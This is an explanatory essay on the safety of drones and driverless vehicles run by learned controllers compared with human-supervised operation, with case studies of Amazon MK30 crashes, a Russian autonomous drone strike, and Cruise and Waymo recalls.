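# Safety of autonomous drones and robots under learned control compared with human-supervised operation

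## Learned control and the roles a person can have

Autonomous drones and robots sense their surroundings and move through them without a person continuously working the controls. Examples include delivery drones, driverless cars and crop-spraying helicopters. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote the software for these machines rule by rule. Now they increasingly train it on recorded data or in a simulator. Trained software that turns sensor readings into actions is a learned controller, which researchers also call a policy.

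Many of these machines still have a supervisor, a person who watches one or more of them and can intervene. Supervisors cost money, so operating companies would like to have each supervisor watch more machines, or to do without supervisors altogether. A machine with a person watching may be safer than one without, but that depends on what the software gets wrong, what the person can see from miles away, and how many seconds the person has to respond.

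### From camera image to motor speed

A delivery drone's software handles perception, planning and control. Perception turns readings from cameras, satellite positioning, lasers and motion sensors into an estimate of where the drone is and what surrounds it. Planning chooses a path. Control turns the path into motor speeds and corrects them many times a second as the wind pushes the drone. If a building crane has gone up on the route, perception has to detect it and estimate its distance, planning has to route the drone around it, and control has to keep the drone on the new path. If perception misses the crane's cable, planning will set a path through the cable and control will follow that path accurately.

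*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this chain and adds that information about uncertainty can be lost at every boundary between its parts. For instance, a perception program might rate a grey smear as 40 percent likely to be a cable but pass on only "path clear".

Hand-written control can be very short. To hold a drone at its planned height, an engineer might write:

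extra thrust = a × (height error) − b × (climb speed)

The drone gets more thrust the further it drops below its planned height, and less the faster it climbs back. Two numbers, a and b, fully determine this behaviour, and another engineer can look them up, question them and change them.

Engineers can replace any part of the chain with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers (weights) that training adjusts. *FLYINGTRUST* (2025), a benchmark for drone navigation, sorts designs by what the network replaces: perception alone, perception and planning, control alone, planning and control, or the whole chain. In a design that replaces the whole chain, called fully end-to-end, one model turns raw sensor readings into low-level commands.

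*PILOT* (2026), which presents a learned planner for drones, acknowledges that people can interpret a design with separate stages, but argues that errors and delays accumulate from one stage to the next and that building the stages takes a great deal of expert work. Some researchers also argue that a map or a list of obstacles discards information that a single network could have used. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a survey of drone navigation, reports that argument, but also notes that early end-to-end models needed very large amounts of training data and that it was hard during training to trace a late failure back to the early action that caused it.

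Many designs fall between fully hand-written and fully learned control. In model predictive control, a hand-written program uses equations of motion to predict the machine's next moments and picks the movement that scores best without breaking stated limits on, say, speed or tilt. A network can adjust what the program aims for while the equations and limits stay as the engineers wrote them. According to *VIGOR-MPC* (2026), controllers that keep this structure remain interpretable and still handle constraints, while also adapting to data. This matters a lot to someone who has to approve a machine, because an inspector can check a written limit.

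### Copying an expert, or practising for a score

Engineers train controllers in two main ways, and often combine them. In imitation learning, they record an expert's actions in many situations and adjust the network's weights to minimize the average squared difference between its actions and the expert's. For drones, the expert is often a program rather than a person. It runs in a simulator with privileged information, such as the exact position of every obstacle, while the network in training gets only the camera view that a real drone would have. *PILOT* uses such an expert, but its network copies the control points of a smooth flight path instead of single commands, because networks that output commands directly tend to produce jerky flight and become less reliable in new scenes.

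A drone that learns by copying an expert is trained on flights that went well. A small error takes it slightly off the expert's path, where there are fewer examples, so its next error is likely to be larger.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert to imitate. The network tries actions, the engineers' scoring rule adds points for progress and subtracts points for collisions, and training adjusts the weights to raise the expected total. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of driving systems, describes this method as more flexible than imitation. Most of the practice takes place in simulators, where crashes do no damage, but simulators never match the real world exactly. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this gap by training a policy to transfer to a real drone that differs markedly from the ones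 in its training. The scoring rule is another weak point. If it counts only speed and collisions, nothing in the training will teach the drone to keep a safe distance from people.

*Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes a learned racing drone that beat world-champion human pilots using only its onboard camera and motion sensors. It also describes a more modest use of learning, in which a network estimates the gap between the physics equations and the drone's real behaviour to make landings more accurate. The newest designs are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in words into motion. One of them, RaceVLA, was trained on expert pilots' flights with labels such as "conservative trajectory", so it can fly in different styles.

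Labels in this field are used loosely. The review discusses Swift, the drone that beat human champions, under end-to-end control, whereas *VIGOR-MPC* groups it with designs in which separate perception software estimates the drone's state and a network then uses that estimate to control the drone. Knowing which parts of a machine are networks is more useful than knowing its label. Swift won on a race course with gates in known places and no bystanders below.

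### What learning changes for safety

Hand-written software also has many faults, but engineers can read it. If a drone brakes too late, they can find the line of code that sets the braking distance and check it against the specification. A neural network has thousands or millions of weights and no such line. Zheng and colleagues, writing about the largest models, say that engineers lose explicit specifications, predictable interfaces, traceable execution, and correctness that others can check. Smaller networks pose the same problem to a lesser degree.

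Unfamiliar inputs are another difficulty. A network trained on summer gardens will still produce an output in the usual format for a garden under snow, possibly with no sign that it is little better than a guess. Zheng and colleagues want perception software to report "unknown" in such cases, together with its uncertainty. They also warn that a high benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole machine behaves correctly, or fails safely, in unforeseen conditions. One response is runtime assurance, in which a simpler, checked system overrides the learned controller before it leaves safe limits. Learning also has advantages. *FLYINGTRUST* notes that learned perception, with the right training, can be more reliable when image quality is poor and can reduce delay. Hand-written rules, too, fail in situations their writers did not foresee.

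Drones running the same network weights will all make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas human pilots' mistakes vary from person to person and day to day. Copies of hand-written software also share their faults, but engineers can usually find the faulty line and correct it in every copy without changing the rest of the program. Retraining a network to fix one fault can change its behaviour in other situations.

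### An invented fleet

A hypothetical company has 100 delivery drones, all with the same learned controller. Together they fly 50,000 hours a year in 12-minute flights, which makes 250,000 flights, or 2,500 per drone. There is one supervisor for every ten drones in the air.

If the controller has a fault that occurs once in 10,000 flights, the owner of a single drone would see it about once in four years and might think it was bad luck. Across the fleet, it would occur 25 times a year.

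A supervisor with a full load of ten drones sees a new flight begin every 72 seconds on average. If the supervisor divides their attention equally, each flight also gets 72 seconds of it. Some problems affect many drones at once. For example, a sudden wind across the city reaches all ten at nearly the same moment.

With one supervisor per drone in the air, the company would pay for 50,000 hours of supervision a year. If each supervisor always watched ten drones instead, it would pay for 5,000. That change would save 90 percent of the hours, so removing supervisors entirely would save only the remaining 10 percent.

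### Where the drone may fly, and what it does when it cannot go on

Every approval limits the places, weather, traffic and tasks in which the machine may operate. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. For the invented fleet, they might be a three-mile radius, daylight and a maximum wind speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed similar limits in Part 108, a rule for drones that fly out of sight of their operators. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones would stay at or below 400 feet, take off from access-controlled sites and fly only in areas the agency has approved. The operating company would also need a procedure for losing contact with a drone.

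That procedure is one case of a safe fallback, the action a machine takes when it cannot continue. A car can often brake to a standstill, but a drone can hover only until its battery runs low. Flying home may take it back through the weather that caused the trouble, and landing straight down may put it on a road. Fallbacks therefore need room, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) provides in layers. The "flight geography" is the airspace where the company plans to fly. A "contingency volume" surrounds it, where the drone may be while the company carries out its contingency procedures. A buffer on the ground extends beyond both, to protect people if the drone leaves that airspace.

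### One delivery, five roles for a person

One of the invented fleet's flights carries soup to a house two miles away. The new crane stands on the route, and the customer's garden has a trampoline. A person's contribution depends on their role, and an easy way to tell the roles apart is to ask what happens if the person looks away.

Under direct remote control, a pilot watches a video feed and uses sticks to steer the drone around the crane and down into the garden. Software may steady the aircraft, but the pilot chooses its course. If the pilot looks away as the drone nears the crane, the drone may well hit it.

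A human is in the loop when a machine does not take a given action until a person commands or approves it. For example, a delivery drone flies itself to a garden, hovers, and sends a picture, but lowers the soup it is carrying only after somebody approves. If nobody answers, it keeps waiting and using up its battery. The term applies to individual actions rather than the whole machine, so the same drone may need approval to lower the soup but not to fly around a crane on the way.

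With a human on the loop, the drone acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. The drone rounds the crane and lowers the soup onto the trampoline unless the supervisor notices and stops it. An intervention means stopping a drone in a hazardous situation when it would otherwise have carried on. A company that also counts recalls for cancelled orders as interventions will have misleading statistics.

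In remote assistance, a distant person answers the machine's queries or suggests a route, while the machine keeps control of its motion. For example, if a drone's software cannot classify a trampoline at the landing spot, the drone hovers and sends a query. The person marks the driveway as a better spot, and the drone plans and flies its own descent. This works well for problems the software detects. If the software classifies the trampoline as lawn, however, the drone sends no query and the person does not learn of the problem.

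In unsupervised operation, no one is watching who could intervene in time to prevent an accident. The software has to handle hazards such as a crane or a trampoline alone, or go to its safe fallback. If a gust can throw the drone into a wall in one second and the supervisor needs five to react, the flight is unsupervised for that hazard, even though a supervisor is assigned to it.

### What "autonomous" means in a press report

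The press usually uses "autonomous" to describe how a machine flies, without mentioning who is watching it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review profile of one such watcher, Trevor Wischnewsky, a remote pilot with the delivery company Flytrex in Texas. According to the summary, Wischnewsky watches up to ten of the company's drones at once rather than flying them, and is trained to take over. Once, when the wind picked up seconds after a take-off, Wischnewsky brought the drone back safely. This is a human on the loop, at the same ratio as in the invented fleet. Such rescues do happen, but the anecdote doesn't establish how often, or what the drone would have done by itself.

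Fortune (2024) reported that the company Rotor's autonomous helicopter had half a dozen communications systems and, "for now", a remote pilot in control. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) describes a simulation in which one person on the ground supervised three aircraft on routes around San Francisco Bay. Lawrence (2026), in *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*, reports the view of Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, that more reliable and more autonomous drones could let police forces expand their drone use without one operator for each drone.

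European law defines the term more strictly. The European Commission uses "autonomous operation" only for flights in which the aircraft "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene", so neither Wischnewsky's drones nor Rotor's helicopter would qualify.

American law has so far dealt with the ratio of drones to pilots instead. The rule for small drones lets a pilot operate only one at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver (Audronis and Abramovitz, *A New Air Traffic Control*). Part 108, which is still a proposal, would have the FAA judge plans to fly several drones case by case. The final text was under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

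For larger or riskier operations, the proposal would require a "flight coordinator", who oversees the drones and intervenes if necessary but needs no pilot's certificate. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary of the public comments, explains that coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system rather than steer. Commenters objected that this removes human intervention as a safety backstop. That seems too strong, since a coordinator who can order a drone to land is still on the loop. The proposal does remove the option of flying the drone by hand, but that loss is serious only where a skilled pilot could have saved a flight that a command to land or return could not.

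## Documented failures of autonomous drones

The best evidence on failures of civilian drones comes from the United States, where the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates aviation accidents and publishes its findings. Most of the well-documented cases involve the MK30, a delivery drone used by Amazon's Prime Air. The MK30 may be no more dangerous than competing drones, but its crashes are better documented.

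The MK30 weighs about 80 pounds. It takes off vertically on six propellers, cruises like an aeroplane and drops its package from about 13 feet, so it does not normally land at a customer's house. According to the FAA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), it then climbs vertically and follows a predefined route home. The same document calls the drone "independently safe" and says it has "detect and avoid" technology. Amazon therefore sets the route in advance, and onboard perception must handle anything the route planners did not know about. The accident records do not show whether engineers trained that perception software from data or wrote it by hand, so these crashes are limited evidence about learned controllers.

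### Two drones and one crane

At 05:30 on 1 October 2025, a mobile crane arrived for roof work at a business in Tolleson, a city west of Phoenix, Arizona, about 1.25 miles from Amazon's Prime Air delivery centre. At 06:58, Amazon's ground surveillance crews made their usual morning scan of the surrounding rooftops and found nothing in the drones' way. The crane's crew raised it between 07:30 and 08:00, and Amazon's next scan was not due until around midday.

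The first drone left at 09:47:24, flew north and turned east at 09:48:08. Its data end 55 seconds later, about 150 feet west of the crane, at its planned height of about 200 feet. The crane operator felt an impact at 09:49 and stopped work. A second drone left the delivery centre at 09:56:25 and hit the crane while the operator was still examining it. Amazon lost contact with the second drone at 09:58:08, about nine minutes after the first collision. These times come from the NTSB's narratives, which the independent research site NTSB Reports reproduces in *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA*. The narratives also describe calm, clear weather with ten miles' visibility.

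Both drones suffered substantial damage, and a battery fire broke out on the ground. The crane had only paint marks. The NTSB recorded no injuries, though Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that one person was checked for smoke inhalation. Gizmodo also reported that the drones were returning to the warehouse, but the flight data show that both had just left it.

The published heights are not quite consistent. The crane operator put the top of the crane at about 197 feet and the impacts at 150 to 165 feet, but the first drone's last recorded height was about 200 feet. The second drone's data show it dropping about 145 feet in the last four seconds and ending about 160 feet beyond the crane. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* describes it as unclear whether that drop came before the impact. A falling object covers 145 feet in about three seconds, so it seems more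 likely that the drone had already hit the boom.

Amazon's information about obstacles was out of date by the time the drones flew, and any obstacle detection the MK30 had did not prevent it from hitting the crane's boom. *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the day after the crash and said they would resume a day later. *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (DroneXL, 2025) quoted a company spokesperson as "confident that there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology" and reported that Amazon added visual inspections for cranes and other moving obstructions.

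DroneXL objects that the MK30 is supposed to detect obstacles by itself, so a remedy that relies on people amounts to admitting that its detection is inadequate. The objection seems fair. Amazon's statement does not make clear whether the drone's perception system could detect a crane boom at cruising height. If it could not, safety on that part of the route depended entirely on two human scans a day. If it could, it failed twice in nine minutes, in good weather, to detect the same large object.

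A person could have prevented both collisions, though probably not by watching the drones' cameras. An MK30 cruises at about 67 miles an hour, or nearly 100 feet a second, so a supervisor who needs five seconds to react must spot the crane's boom from about 500 feet away. Somebody watching one video feed might manage that, but somebody watching ten probably would not. A second scan at 08:30 or a phone call from the building site would have been far more reliable, since the crane had stood on the route for almost two hours before the first drone reached it.

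The second collision would have been even easier to prevent, because the second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first drone's data ended. A supervisor who noticed the loss and stopped departures on that route would have saved the second drone, without needing quick reactions or flying skill. Software could apply the same rule, grounding every drone on a route when one disappears without explanation. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, a pilots' group, told the FAA that the two crashes "would seem to indicate that a systemic problem exists". Whatever the perception fault turns out to be, the association is right in at least one respect, because the loss of the first drone did not stop the second from taking off.

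### Motors off at 217 feet

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first dropped a package at a dummy house, returned to its landing pad and cut power to all six propellers while still 217 feet up. Four minutes later, the second also cut power to its propellers, at 183 feet.

Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, traces the crashes to faulty readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The readings led the software to register a landing and shut down the propellers. According to Bloomberg, NTSB documents showed that a software update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain, and the drones were flying through light rain.

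Sources disagree about the rain. DroneDJ (2025) and other outlets repeated Bloomberg's account of it, but FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's entry for one of the crashes, gives a probable cause that does not mention weather: "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". The update is therefore well established as the cause. Rain may have triggered the bad readings, but the final finding does not support citing these crashes as proof that drones cannot fly in rain.

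Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath, called squat switches, that are pushed in on landing. Its software registered a landing only if at least two of three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) detected one, so a false lidar reading alone would not have stopped the motors. Engineers left the switches off the MK30, and people familiar with the program told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented the crashes. An Amazon spokesperson called that kind of assumption "irresponsible" and said the company had found other ways to do the switches' job. Amazon has since combined several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading cannot cause an accident, which suggests that one previously could.

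No published finding links these crashes to a learned component. The software that turns off the motors after touchdown looks like an ordinary hand-written rule that received a wrong height. A supervisor could not have done much either. A fall from 217 feet takes about four seconds, too little time to notice that the motors have stopped, understand why and restart six propellers. In the four minutes before the second crash, a supervisor might have been able to keep the other drone in the air, but it would still have had to land using the same software before its battery ran out. The people who tested and released the update were best placed to prevent the crashes.

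Amazon paused commercial drone deliveries in January 2025 and said the crashes were not the "primary reason". It also disclosed that dust near Phoenix could disturb its drones' height readings. The FAA approved changes to the height-sensing system on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April.

During that pause, an MK30 crashed in a test of its safe fallback, which Amazon calls a safe contingent landing. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes the flight at Pendleton on 21 February. Staff deliberately put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it, hit the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then made an unplanned climb, started to oscillate and crashed. The operating company reported no mechanical failure.

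In this accident, the software detected one hazard and moved the drone into another. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the aircraft's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, but its coded findings include "Aircraft control - Pilot" under personnel issues. An analyst who counted accidents by code alone could therefore attribute this one to human error. A remote pilot with 215 hours on the MK30 was in charge of the flight, but nothing in the report suggests that this pilot ordered the descent or the climb.

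### Cables above back gardens

Delivery drones must avoid both temporary obstacles, such as cranes, and cables that may stay in place for years. On 18 November 2025, weeks after Amazon's Prime Air began deliveries in Waco, Texas, one of its MK30 drones dropped a package in a customer's garden and hit an internet cable as it climbed away. According to Air Freight News, which relayed a CNBC report based on video of the incident, one of the drone's six propellers became entangled in the cable, then the motors shut down and the drone made a controlled descent. No one was hurt, and Amazon reported the incident to the FAA and paid for the cable.

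A similar accident a year later caused more damage. On 20 November 2026, an MK30 delivered shampoo to Jim Brennan's house in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, then struck a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away and lost a propeller. According to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*, it came down on a neighbour's garage or shed and caught in power lines, and the electricity company briefly cut the power so that the drone could be removed. Amazon said no one was injured.

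*Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026) quotes Brennan, who was standing in the garden and saw the collision coming: "All of a sudden I realized it's under a wire." The drone either did not detect the wire or did not act on it. Brennan had no way to stop the drone, and a remote supervisor might not have had the same view. A camera pointing down at the package would not show a cable overhead.

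It is also unclear how the drone hit the cable while climbing, since an aircraft that descends past a cable and climbs back along the same vertical line should miss it. If the MK30 came straight down, either it or the cable must have moved sideways while the drone was low, which would make this mainly a control problem. If it approached at an angle, a vertical climb would take it through air it had not yet crossed, which would make this mainly a planning problem. In either case, the perception system could have prevented the impact by detecting the cable, though that is hard because a cable can be thinner than a pencil.

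A remote supervisor has little time to intervene once the climb begins, because household cables often hang only a few feet above the height at which the drone hovers. There is no such hurry before the climb, so a company could require a person to approve each departure from a garden, although this would use some battery. Inspecting each garden for cables before the first delivery and marking them on the drone's map would be cheaper. Neither method requires anyone to watch the rest of the flight.

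The two strikes also show how much a fallback landing depends on luck. According to FLYING, the MK30 makes a safe contingent landing by switching to vertical flight and using its perception system to find a clear spot. In Waco the drone came down without hitting anything else, but in Michigan it ended up on a roof and in power lines, which suggests it could no longer steer well enough after losing a propeller.

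Prime Air was making nearly 6,000 flights a day at the time of the Michigan crash, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026). At that volume, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 flights, like the one in the invented fleet, would occur about four times a week. The number of crashes alone is therefore a poor measure of safety, and a crash rate also needs something to be compared with.

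### A drone attack with no operator at the end

The Amazon drones' collisions with a crane and a garage were unintended. But in an armed attack, people may die because a machine does what its users intend, and a more reliable controller may make it deadlier. The attack on Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine, was intentional but also involved a malfunction.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had sent the drone towards the station and that its software chose the final target. The drone then failed to get around a nearby building and exploded beside it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International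 Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths.

Investigators have several reasons to believe nobody was steering. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drones that struck the city had no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the half-dozen or so in that group was transmitting. This is good evidence against a remote pilot, but it does not establish that the drone chose a target, because an aircraft can fly to preset coordinates without a radio link or learned software. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) makes this point and gives more weight to the onboard software. Ukrainian experts say they read the software and found which kinds of object the system had been trained to attack.

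All of this evidence comes from one side in a war. Reporters photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. The claim that software chose the target is credible, and the physical evidence and the code support each other, but no neutral body has confirmed it.

This is the only case here with direct evidence of a learned component, and that evidence covers only target recognition. It is not known why the drone failed to get around the building. The failure changed where the explosion happened and probably who died. If everything had worked, the drone would have hit a petrol station in a city, perhaps killing more people. People decided to attack such a place. Regina Kharchenko, the acting mayor, told CNN that Russian drones struck petrol stations in the city 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, killing four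 people.

A person with a video link could have called off the attack on seeing civilians, but could also have steered around the building and hit the station. In civilian flying, a supervisor usually wants the same outcome as the people on the ground, which was not the case here. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, believes Russia is looking for the system's mistakes in order to fix them, and fixing them would not make anyone in Zaporizhzhia safer. The attack therefore should not go into the same statistics as delivery accidents, although it shows that a learned system can reach a city with no one able to stop it.

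### Two failures with no known learned part

A YFQ-42A Dark Merlin, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics is developing to fly with crewed fighters, crashed in April 2026. The company's aircraft president, David Alexander, blamed a glitch in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

That places the fault in the control system. An autopilot can be entirely hand-written, like the height formula in the previous section, and nothing in Alexander's description suggests that this one was learned. The software was new, as it was in the Pendleton crashes of December 2024. Aircraft with long, safe records can still fail after an update, whether or not it contains a neural network.

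In May 2026, about 1,000 drones were performing a light show above Darling Harbour in Sydney when many of them left their formation and almost 90 fell into the water. No one was injured. The researchers Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts write in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) that the failure "has been blamed on radio interference". Light-show drones normally follow a choreography written in advance, and nothing in the account suggests that a learned component was involved.

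The drones apparently failed together because they shared a radio environment. Supervisors could hardly have rescued 90 drones one by one. They might have sent a single command for all the drones to land, but such a command normally travels by radio and may not arrive when interference is the problem. Mejias and Roberts argue that industry and regulators concentrate on preventing failures and say much less about what an aircraft should do after one. Flying the show over water, which helped in this case, is a simple example of planning for what happens after a failure.

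### The cases by cause

| Main cause | Case | Learned part | Person supervising | Could a person have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated obstacle information, with no effective avoidance on board | Tolleson, October 2025, two collisions | Not established | Ground crews scanned twice a day; remote supervision not described | Yes, with a later scan; for the second drone, also by stopping departures |
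| Wrong height after a software update | Pendleton, December 2024, two crashes | No sign of one | Not described | Not during the fall; possibly by testing the update further |
| Perception or planning during a safe fallback | Pendleton, February 2025 | Not established | A remote pilot | Unclear |
| Undetected or unavoided cable | Waco, November 2025, and Michigan, November 2026 | Not established | Not described | Probably, by surveying the garden or checking before the climb |
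| Deliberate attack, followed by a failure to avoid a building | Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Yes, in target recognition | Nobody in the final stage | Yes, by not launching it; with a radio link, perhaps also by calling it off |
| Control, in a new autopilot | YFQ-42A, April 2026 | No sign of one | Not described | Unknown |
| Communications (reported radio interference) | Sydney, May 2026 | No sign of one | Not described | Doubtful once the interference had begun |

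None of these accidents is known to have begun with a broken part. The MK30s in Waco and Michigan damaged their propellers by hitting cables. This pattern may reflect the choice of cases more than how drones usually fail, since the news seldom covers failures such as worn-out motors.

"Not described" appears so often in the table because investigators rarely publish much about supervision. In its narratives on Tolleson, the NTSB does not name a remote pilot, give the number of drones each person was watching, or say whether anyone had noticed the loss of the first drone before the second took off. It also does not say whether the drones' cameras registered the boom. The entry for the second drone lists two uninjured people without identifying them. The NTSB's account is a factual report and gives no probable cause, although the board put the investigation in a class meant to identify underlying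 safety issues, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*.

The NTSB may never investigate smaller accidents. It declined to investigate the Waco cable strike, calling it a "non-action event", so the FAA's inquiry is the only federal one. A similar cable brought down another MK30 a year later. In late November 2026, the NTSB had not yet decided whether to investigate the Michigan crash. Federal regulators were also looking into an MK30 that had hit an apartment building.

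The largest gap in the public record is accidents that were avoided. If a drone avoids hitting a crane because a supervisor orders it to wait, or because its own software detects the crane and flies around it, there is no accident and usually no public report. Readers therefore cannot tell from accident reports alone whether supervisors or software prevent more crashes. Anyone deciding whether to remove the supervisor needs the operating company's logs of interventions and automatic avoidance manoeuvres, including those that turned out to be unnecessary.

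## Documented failures of driverless vehicles and robots on the ground

A company whose driverless cars have a safety defect must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, even if the remedy is only a software update. These reports deserve some scepticism because companies write them about their own products. But they explain why the software behaved as it did, which the drone accident records seldom do, though they rarely state which parts of the software are learned.

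### The robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard and steered right, but still hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

The software was supposed to pull over or stay put after a collision, depending on the location and apparent severity of the impact. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), it wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and ordered the car to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), which draws on an external investigation that Cruise commissioned, adds that the car did not detect the pedestrian beneath it. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car, but staying put would have been safer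 with a person under the car.

The Cruise car had already stopped, so a person could have looked at the camera images before it moved again, whereas nobody had time to help when Amazon's drones cut their motors over Oregon. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging. A human would have to approve only one action, moving off after a collision. A car waiting in a traffic lane may be hit from behind, but collisions are rare enough for a company to accept the delay. The paper also suggests keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology is still developing, although an Uber test car with a safety driver killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

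*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* reports that Cruise's remote-assistance contractors seemed to know of the dragging almost immediately, while the company's crisis team had to work it out on its own early the next morning. Cruise then failed to volunteer this part of the accident to regulators.

Cruise estimated that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 cars. Assuming each drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have such a collision between once every two years and five times a year. Cruise wrote an update that would have kept the car still, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

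### Stopped for the bus, then moving again

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, after media reports that one of its cars had driven around a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. American drivers must generally stop for such a bus because children may be crossing. The investigation covered about 2,000 cars, according to the agency's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

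NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and move it on, even though the law required the car to wait.

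The fault appeared only when the courtesy feature and the new prediction method worked together, so testing each one alone could easily have missed it. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The company recalled 3,067 cars in December, reporting 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), counts six vehicles that passed the bus, including the Waymo car, so five human drivers also broke the law.

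This case is direct evidence against assuming that human supervision makes a driverless car safer. The car had stopped correctly and sent the agent the right question, and it would probably have stayed stopped if the agent had answered "Yes". The case also reflects poorly on the software, which let the car proceed after a one-word answer while the stop arms were still out. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause or said whether the agent was overloaded.

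In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo cars, into whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to the agency happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. This does not establish that the update made things worse, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period after the fix may have been longer. Also, no change to the courtesy feature would have corrected the agent in Michigan. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March.

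### Cones, closed ramps and hand signals

Waymo's cars have also driven into freeway roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day, in which cars did so after failing to recognise ramp-closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed this to software that failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

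As with the two drones that hit one crane in Arizona, closing the road to the whole fleet after the first car entered by mistake might have kept several others out, though the recall report does not give the times between entries. Remote assistance was less likely to help in Phoenix, because the cars had not recognised the closure and so nothing triggered a query.

Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated its software in June and recalled 3,871 cars. The update improved recognition of roadworks and slowed cars that might be inside them. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that still entered roadworks. But Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites a later recall reporting that cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and another three times on 9 November.

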